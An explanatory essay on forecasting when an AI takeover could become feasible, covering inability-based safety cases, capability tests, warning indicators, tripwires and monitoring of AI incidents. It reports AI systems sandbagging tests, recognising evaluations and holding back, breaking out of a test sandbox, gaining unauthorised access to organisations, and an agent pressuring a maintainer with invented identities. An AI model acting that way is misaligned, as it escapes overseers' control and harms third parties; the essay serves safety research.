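In an older study, covered in The Decoder's *AI researchers discover "Law of the Weakest Link" in language models*, researchers from Meta and the University of Illinois tested the models of 2024 on tasks that needed two abilities at once, such as Spanish and image recognition. In 38 of 58 cases, the models did worse on the combination than on either skill alone. In the other 20, the result fell between the two but closer to the weaker one.

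If the weaker ability alone had set the result, the combined score would have equaled the lower of the two. A score below both is closer to the product of the two success rates, as when 90% and 80% give 72%. The models in the study are long out of date, so its numbers can't be used to judge today's systems. But the result is a reason to test abilities together, because separate scores can make a combination look easier than it is.

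### Naming the second and third limits

Forecasters should name the next limits as well as the current one, because the limit can move. Suppose two forecasters each name only strategic coherence as the bottleneck and expect it to reach its threshold in 2034. Their forecasts look identical, but the first expects physical action to reach its threshold in 2033 and funding in 2029, while the second expects physical action in 2028 and funding in 2027. If a breakthrough brings coherence in 2027, the first forecaster's date moves one year earlier, to 2033, and the second's moves six years earlier, to 2028.

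The third limit matters if the second is also removed. If hired workers could replace robots from 2027 onward, the first forecaster's scenario would become feasible in 2029, when funding arrived, four years earlier than the revised date.

A single advance might remove more than one limit. A system on stolen servers is probably limited first by its judgment and its ability to plan against people, and next by its ability to keep workers cooperating and to earn money on a very large scale. Much better judgment would also help it manage workers and replace lost customers, so those later limits might delay it less than today's evidence on them suggests.

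## Can one missing capability justify calling an AI system safe?

An AI system can't carry out a takeover scenario if it lacks a capability the scenario requires. Developers use this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls it an inability argument and compares the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. Jailing an adult robber also protects the diamond, but only if the robber can't escape.

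The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires capability X.
2. This system lacks X.
3. If the system had X, our tests would have shown it.
4. Nothing will supply X before the next test.

The third premise supports the second, because failed tests are usually the main evidence that X is missing.

Inability arguments are attractive because a developer only has to show that the system lacks one capability that a takeover requires. The developer doesn't have to measure the other capabilities or find out what the system's goals are, which is much harder than testing its skills. The conclusion also holds if someone steals the system or the developer publishes it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Few safety arguments are stronger for a system that weak.

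Other researchers have built on the idea. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applies it to cyberattacks and sets out what such a case would have to contain. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that divides the claim into several "red lines", each a capability the system must not have. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

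### An inability argument in use

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, Anthropic considered the risk that AI systems could automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, and that humanity might lose control as a result. It rated this risk "very low" because its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating such research. Anthropic tested this mainly on AI research, as a stand-in for the other fields.

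Anthropic's automated tests were no longer much help. The model came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one set. On another it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought this more likely than not. They said that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and was poor at revising its plans when new information arrived. The missing capability was largely what this reference calls strategic coherence.

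METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest answer available in the survey of 16 people was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Five people first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up, four of them changed to the lowest one, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

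Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published argument was too weak to support it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

### Does the harm require the missing capability?

METR also questioned the first premise. AI systems might do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction of research. METR thinks this could speed up AI progress enormously. A model could therefore fail Anthropic's test for full automation and still make the harm possible.

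The first premise is even harder to defend for a takeover. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans and carrying them out despite obstacles
- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation

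They describe the list as incomplete and report that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities a system would need, and at what level. But they conclude that a system would have to use several capabilities together, over long periods and in the real world.

The list covers the three main candidates for the limiting capability unevenly. Strategic coherence is close to the first item. Funding is covered only indirectly, because a system that copies itself needs computing power to run the copies. The list omits physical action, so a developer could test for all seven capabilities without learning whether robots can keep a power station running.

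Stix and colleagues found no consensus on the necessary capabilities or their thresholds, and they point out that official lists differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes tendencies, such as resisting changes to one's goals, which are not capabilities. Companies' thresholds differ too. For AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI development, so a model could cross one without crossing the other.

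Separate thresholds can also miss combinations. Suppose a system can get into a company's network 30% of the time by hacking and 30% of the time by deceiving an employee. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

If evaluators set the danger level for each skill at 50%, neither test raises concern, although the system gets in more often than not.

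The first premise also matters for threats other than takeover. In a September 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons", meaning chemical and biological ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace such talent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to this focus in *Anthropic Risk Report*, when Anthropic adopted it in its August risk report. He considers the lack of experts a reasonable main concern but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways to develop such weapons.

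### Does the system really lack it?

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups together the claims that a system can't cause serious harm and that training makes it refuse harmful instructions, but the two need different evidence. Further training can remove a refusal and leave the skill intact, so a claim that a model can't do something has to rest on genuine attempts that failed.

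The answer also depends on whether "the system" means one AI agent or many. Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments generally impractical for large collections of AI systems. Evaluators usually test one agent or a few, but a takeover attempt could involve thousands, using tools and hired people to make up for their weaknesses. Such a group may be able to do things that one agent can't do in a test.

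### Would the tests have shown it?

Since evaluators can't safely test the most dangerous abilities directly, they use proxy tasks, safer tasks meant to require the same skills. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the danger is an AI system that supports itself on the internet and builds up a fortune. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Failure is reassuring only if a system that can't open an account also can't earn money another way.

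Ordinary instructions may not bring out everything a model can do, so Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of people doing the proxy task, then testing it again. This can still miss a capability, for instance if there are too few examples or the model would have succeeded by a different method from the one they show. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when such training is a reliable check.

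Models may also underperform on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that some models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Tests can miss differences that appear in ordinary use, too. In one study, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than other models, though their benchmark scores were similar.

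### Will it stay missing?

A system can change after its test. It may learn from its work, users may retrain it, and programmers may give it better scaffolding. If the developer has published the model, nobody can withdraw it when this happens.

Clymer and colleagues propose establishing a margin of safety by also testing the system on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails even those, a modest improvement will not make it dangerous. The necessary margin depends partly on how long it has to last. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the relevant capability grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, the best models would improve 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A safety argument that covers whatever models a company will be running six months from now therefore needs at least a 3.2-fold margin. An argument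 about one fixed model can rely on a smaller margin, but it still has to allow for better tools.

### What a failed test is worth

Because AI capabilities are so uncertain, Stix and colleagues advise officials to focus on three things they can control today: a system's deployment context (where people use it and what for), its affordances and its permissions. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army, for example, poses less risk than one that helps aim weapons. They recommend giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires.

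They present this as a complement to research on capabilities and don't expect it to be enough forever. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will have growing incentives to loosen them.

Capability tests still carry information, even if experts disagree about the exact requirements. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has X. A test misses X in 10% of the systems that have it, and never reports X in a system that lacks it. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the system has X falls to

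(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

This is good news even if X is helpful but not necessary for a takeover. But the same result is less reassuring for a stronger system. If the chance that the system has X was 90% before the test, perhaps because the previous model almost had it, the chance is still 47% after a negative result.

Restrictions and tests can reinforce each other. If there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability and an independent 10% chance that the restrictions fail, the chance of both is 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because a system with undetected abilities is more likely to get around its restrictions.

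### Reassurance shrinks before the last limit falls

Suppose a takeover needs three capabilities and a system tests negative for all of them. Each negative result has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system has all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all the errors have the same cause, the three results are right or wrong together, and the chance is 10%.

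The table also shows what happens as systems improve and tests begin to detect the capabilities one by one. In the middle column, a shared fault makes every report wrong in 5% of cases, and independent errors raise each report's total error rate to 10%.

| Capabilities still reported absent | Chance that all three are present: independent errors | Half the errors shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
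| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the errors are independent, the chance that the system has all three capabilities rises a hundredfold when only the last still appears to be missing. If the errors share one cause, the other two apparently missing capabilities never added any protection. A system with all three might still not attempt a takeover, or might have no opportunity, but inability would no longer be a reason to call it safe.

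Shared causes are plausible because the same team may run every test with the same inadequate tools, or a model may recognize tests in general and hold back on all of them. For example, Anthropic's first claim in its August 2026 risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he is skeptical of the evidence because it comes from tests that a model with such capabilities might recognize.

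Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in September. Its August report assessed an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A developer whose tests stop registering improvements has less evidence of safety, even if the capability is still missing.

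Developers don't expect inability arguments to last. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found the model's limited abilities and apparent lack of dangerous goals reassuring, but not sufficient on their own. Its February report recommends that companies add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about a model's behavior as risks become harder to rule out. Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail for any system that can do half of all mental work in a large economy, because such a system could probably also support itself and spread on the internet.

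For cyberattacks, this change has already happened at OpenAI. OpenAI had judged that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were below the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In August 2026, it announced that it could no longer rule out that level for its next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against misuse, so its case for safety now depends on whether those protections work.

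## Where should one look for warning signs?

A safety case that rests on a missing capability holds only until AI systems gain that capability, so anyone who relies on one needs advance warning. Indicators, which are measurable quantities that show how far a component is from its threshold, can provide it. A watch list needs indicators for the binding component, for the components likely to bind next, and for substitutes, because a different component can become the binding one and a system can sometimes work around the component it lacks.

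Strategic coherence is probably the capability that limits a takeover attempt starting on stolen servers. Warning signs for such an attempt might include the indicators below, which are illustrations. Some would be expensive to measure.

| Component or substitute | Possible indicator | Reason to watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic coherence | How many weeks an agent keeps a project going while a paid team tries to stop it | Probably binding |
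| Funding | The most an agent has earned in a month after paying for its own computing | Next in line |
| Physical work by robots | How many days a data center runs with nobody on site | Next in line if people refuse to cooperate |
| Physical work by hired people | How many people take paid instructions from an AI agent that no person supervises | Substitute for robots |
| Authority that people hand over | The share of an organization's decisions that AI makes without review | Could make a long, hostile plan unnecessary |

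Substitutes for a missing capability are easy to overlook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a think tank's analysis of that summer's AI incidents, includes a small example. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had access to the real internet because of a configuration error. It tried to open an account on a site that distributes software, but it needed an email address to do so, and a phone number to get the email address. Claude tried to get money for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email provider and opened the account anyway. Anyone watching only whether the model could get money would have concluded that it was stuck.

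### What makes an indicator useful

A useful warning sign appears early. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) warns that once loss of control is evident, it may be too late to prevent. Deaths caused by AI would be strong evidence of danger but a poor early warning.

A good warning sign is also measurable, so two people who apply it to the same system get the same answer. "Robots are becoming more capable" is too vague to measure, but one can check whether a robot worked for 1,000 hours between repairs.

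A warning sign should be hard to game. A company can film a robot 50 times and publish the one attempt that worked, but it can't easily fake a year of repair bills from independent customers.

Finally, a warning sign needs to be tied to a threshold. A number that rises every month is alarming, but it is little help in estimating the remaining time unless we know what level would be high enough for a takeover.

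These qualities often conflict. An agent's score on a programming test changes early and is easy to measure, but it is only loosely connected to a takeover. A six-month contest between an agent and a team of investigators would be much closer to the real threshold, but the result would come six months after the test began.

### How early must the alarm sound?

If a capability doubles at a steady pace, the time left before it reaches its threshold is

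lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Suppose a measure doubles every 3.6 months, as the longest time horizons on METR's software tasks have done recently. A system at one eighth of the threshold is then three doublings, or 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months, away from reaching it.

Someone planning a response has to calculate in the other direction:

alarm level = threshold × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

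If the response takes 12 months, there is time for 3.3 doublings, so the alarm must sound at about one tenth of the threshold. With a doubling time of seven months, it can sound as late as about 30% of the threshold.

| Time needed to respond | Alarm level if the measure doubles every 3.6 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% of the threshold | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
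| 24 months | 1% | 9% |

The response time has to include the time needed to notice the problem and agree on what to do. If evaluators test only every three months, the latest result may be three months old, so a 12-month response needs 15 months of notice. Then, at the faster pace, the alarm level falls from one tenth of the threshold to about one eighteenth.

A response that takes two years would have to begin at 1% of the threshold, when few people would take the alarm seriously. Governments and companies should therefore prepare responses that take a long time, such as a new monitoring agency or much stronger computer security, before any alarm.

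These calculations assume steady growth, so the alarm will give less notice than planned if growth speeds up. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute cited a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, an alarm set at 30% gives about a year's notice. If the measure then doubled every 3.6 months, the notice would be only about six months.

Progress can also be sudden. If a new model is four times better than the last, capability could rise from 6% of the threshold to 25% in a day, skipping past an alarm set at 10% and leaving about seven months before the threshold is reached. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A test that recorded only success or failure would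 have shown no progress until the breakout.

If growth stalls, the alarm turns out to be false, and people may ignore the next one. Some measures also can't keep doubling. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is already 41.3%, so it can double only once more.

A misjudged threshold can do as much harm. If the true threshold is half the estimate, the time left to respond shrinks by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster pace and seven at the slower one. If the true threshold is a tenth of the estimate, an alarm set at one tenth of the estimate sounds only when the system reaches the true threshold. Errors that large are possible. Stix and colleagues point out that AI companies use varying proxy measures to set thresholds for capabilities such as AI research, and didn't design those thresholds around loss of control.

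One precaution is to base warnings on the lowest plausible threshold. Suppose a takeover needs a time horizon between 200 and 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported in November 2026, models would reach the low end of that range in 10 months and the high end in 22. If the response takes a year, it should already have begun. However, the range is invented, and time horizons measure only part of strategic coherence.

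### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

In the Asterisk debate on self-sufficient AI, the interviewer asked Cotra and Lee what evidence they could use within two or three years to judge whether Cotra's ten-year forecast was on track.

Cotra wants to know why robot hands are still poor. If somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as companies gain experience, but the obstacle is more serious if nobody knows how to build one at any price. She would plot the quality of robot hands and the output of humanoid robots separately. She would also move her forecast later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving altogether, which looks unlikely after the gains of 2026.

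Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

Cotra's most ambitious proposal is a map of the whole AI supply chain, showing which tasks people and machines now do at the chipmaker TSMC, in power production and at every other stage. Updating the map each year would show how quickly the number of people that AI systems depend on is falling. Of all these proposals, the map is most closely tied to a threshold, because AI systems are self-sufficient when that number reaches zero. It would also be the hardest to produce, since chipmakers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

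Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it means if, by 2029, specialized machines do 97% of the work in chip factories but companies still make few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress, because automation had taken over more of the supply chain. Lee would take it as a sign that people will remain essential, because he expects specialized machines to keep needing people to carry parts and make repairs. He calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine", since only a robot that can do any job could replace the last few workers.

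Recording these predictions now prevents either side from reinterpreting the result later to fit their own view. But counting humanoid robots would give no warning of the biological route to self-sufficiency that Cotra also considers possible, so the watch list would need a separate indicator for it, such as how much of a biology laboratory's work AI systems direct.

### Tripwires

An indicator does little good if nobody has decided what to do when it reaches the alarm level. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, considered "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. He called the capabilities that trigger such protections tripwires, and proposed six:

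- guiding a nonexpert through making a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state program develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it

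He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, could cause damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, and would need protections that take a long time to prepare. If a quick fix is enough, a company can apply it at the first sign of danger and doesn't need a tripwire.

Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. A limit eval for weapons, for example, might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory project that is as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails those would probably fail the limit eval too. Once a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could show that it is safe, so the company should assume it may have the dangerous capability.

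The tripwire for AI research is the most relevant to takeover scenarios. Karnofsky expects AI systems to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because AI companies train for it, experiments are quick and little of the work is physical. AI research also draws on planning, troubleshooting and coordination, which are parts of strategic coherence. But he pictured AI systems as remote workers and deliberately left out tasks that need a physical presence, so a company could comply with all six tripwires without noticing that robots had learned to run a power station.

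When Karnofsky wrote, three companies had published detailed frameworks along these lines. Some of the frameworks have since come to address risks closer to takeover. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

Companies' models have also begun to reach the capability thresholds the companies set for themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against misuse, which is how an if-then commitment is meant to work. But the public had less than five weeks' notice that the model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, far too little for a response that takes a year.

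### Watching systems in use

Tests before release can miss how an AI system behaves with real customers, old software and busy supervisors. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) proposed monitoring AI systems in the world with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigation and nuclear non-proliferation, and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They rated each trace by how easily analysts could detect it and how much it would reveal.

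Three methods came out as priorities:

- collecting conversations in which users caught an AI system deceiving them or ignoring instructions
- looking for signs that a system has copied itself or made unexpected connections, for instance in public records of internet addresses
- comparing what a system tells its supervisors with what it actually does

The practitioners ranked constant activity at inhuman speed last, because an AI system could easily imitate a human schedule. They had more confidence in signs such as a system doing far more than its task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

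Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) have already used the first method in *Scheming in the wild*, searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that involved scheming (defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behavior, such as disregarding direct instructions. None was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold, so increased public interest alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The count has kept growing, with the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reporting more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June.

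This method is fast. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that ordinary incident databases rely heavily on news reports and can take months to add a case, and that the EU's AI Act gives companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident. An emergency response might need the information within minutes.

But nobody knows how many incidents a month would mean that a takeover had become feasible. And if people used AI agents five times as much in March as in October, a 4.9-fold increase in incidents would mean that agents had become no more likely to misbehave. The count reflects what AI systems are inclined to do more than what they are able to do, so it complements capability tests but can't replace them.

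Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to supply the missing thresholds with a scale like those governments use for terrorism threats. It runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. The level depends on how widespread the incidents are and how many of seven worrying behaviors, such as deception and unauthorized resource acquisition, occur together.

Applying the scale still requires much judgment, as the summer's incidents show. In one, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The Institute for Security and Technology, where the scale originated, identified three of the seven behaviors in this case but rated the incidents at level 2, although its description of level 3 includes two or more of them occurring in the same system. The lower rating is defensible because the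 incidents were isolated, but another analyst could reasonably have chosen level 3, and a government that had promised to act at that level would then have had to do so.

Open-source monitoring also has a more basic limit. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few companies that run leading models the most reliable place to look, because an agent that uses those models has to send its requests there. They suggest outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access, but acknowledge that most of the relevant network data isn't public. A system running entirely on stolen servers also wouldn't need to send those requests. Open-source monitoring is better suited to AI systems inside institutions, where procurement records and budgets might show a gradual transfer of authority.

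Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an international monitoring body would take two or three years to establish and cost about $50 million over that time. Because of that delay, waiting for an alarm before building it would make little sense.

### Choosing questions by how much the answers would teach

Someone with a long list of possible indicators can rank them by how much each would change the forecast, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls the value of information. A result counts for more if it would change people's minds a lot and if it has a realistic chance of happening.

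Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeover will be feasible by 2035. She considers two indicators for 2028:

- A chip factory runs for a year without workers. She gives this a 1% chance. It would raise her forecast to 90%, and its absence would lower it to 9.2%.
- An AI agent supports itself for six months while a paid team tries to stop it. She gives this a 40% chance. It would raise her forecast to 16%, and its absence would lower it to 6%.

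The automated factory indicator changes her forecast by 1.6 percentage points on average, and the agent indicator changes it by 4.8. The agent is therefore the better use of her attention, even though the factory would be much more dramatic.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied a more technical version of this measure to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would change their minds, and used the interviews to write 75 precise questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would affect their views. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

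The exact ranking is weak evidence because the eight forecasters made some of their judgments in a minute or less. The most informative question in the comparison was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. Seeing that happen would teach forecasters a lot, but only after many people had died. A watch list should therefore rank indicators by how much they reveal while there is still time to act.

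The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives another reason for modest expectations. It describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical skeptic put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow this gap, but the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of it.

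Worried participants and skeptics mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Both groups cared about tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. AI's economic effects and many ordinary measures of its progress mattered little to either group. If a response needs broad political agreement, the most valuable indicators are those that both sides accept in advance.

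### Where the proposals leave a gap

| Proposal | What it covers best | When a warning would come |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Lee's observations | Physical action | Probably years before machines could replace people |
| Karnofsky's tripwires | Weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI research | When a company tests a model |
| Monitoring by Bollinger and colleagues | Deception, copying and unauthorized use of resources | During small incidents or an actual attempt |
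| Questions ranked by McCaslin and colleagues | Any component, depending on the question | Depends on the question |

None of these proposals includes a direct test of how long an AI system can keep a plan or an income going while people work against it. That is a serious gap, because this ability is probably what limits a takeover from outside. Evaluators could test it on a closed network, with an agent trying to keep a simulated business open while a skilled team tries to shut it down. They would have to repeat the test with new teams and rules, because an agent might otherwise learn one team's habits.

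### How a watch list can mislead

Watching only for the last missing capability gives the least warning. Suppose again that an AI gains funding in year 2, the ability to hire people in year 3 and strategic coherence in year 4. The scenario becomes feasible in year 4, so funding gives two years' notice, hiring gives one and coherence gives none. Measuring partial progress on coherence helps, but only if the estimate of how much coherence the scenario requires is about right.

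Once an indicator is public, developers can train models on the test, either deliberately or because it has leaked into the training data. The score then rises faster than the ability and causes a false alarm. A missed warning is more dangerous, and could happen because a model recognizes the test and holds back, or because a company avoids improving the one skill that would trigger costly protections. Bollinger and colleagues expect AI systems to learn to evade well-known monitoring methods, so they recommend publishing the general approach and sharing the details only with trusted practitioners. But outsiders can't check a secret test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold and some old test questions while keeping the current ones private.

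A company may also develop a system with the missing capability before releasing it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones and the measure doubles every 3.6 months, the internal models score about three times as high. An alarm set at one tenth of the threshold and based on public models would then go off when the internal models were already at nearly a third, leaving six months instead of 12 before they reached the threshold. Indicators for coherence should therefore cover the strongest models inside companies.

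Even in a developer's own test runs, warning signs can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs and found three cases it had missed in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The earliest dated from April.

In other cases the danger grows after release. Users give a model better tools, companies connect it to more machines, and supervisors who have seen it succeed many times stop checking its work. Robots that pass every test are of little use to a takeover until companies have installed thousands of them. For physical action and delegated authority, measuring what people have installed and permitted is at least as important as measuring what the best model can do.

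### One indicator or many?

Suppose evaluators have the resources for either one thorough indicator that gives timely warning 90% of the time, or three less thorough ones that each do so 60% of the time. Each indicator covers only one of the three components. If the evaluators are 60% sure that coherence is the binding component, using the thorough indicator for coherence gives them a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of a timely warning, while covering all three components gives them 60%. The thorough indicator is better only if they are more than two thirds sure which component is binding.

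Tracking several indicators also produces more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 27% with three independent indicators. Acting only when at least two raise an alarm cuts this to about 3%, but evaluators would then miss a breakthrough in the binding component alone.

There is less reason to spread effort across the components if a single general ability drives them all, because a good indicator of one would then give warning of the others. But the Forecasting Research Institute could not determine how strongly the answers to its questions are correlated.

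The evidence on planning against opponents is thin, so it would be hard to justify being much more than two-thirds sure that coherence is the limit. The best approach is probably to test coherence under opposition thoroughly and repeatedly, and to run cheap checks on funding, robots, hired labor and delegated authority. If a check shows a sharp rise, evaluators can pay for a thorough test of that component too. They would have to arrange the money and access in advance, because negotiating after an alarm would use up part of the lead time.
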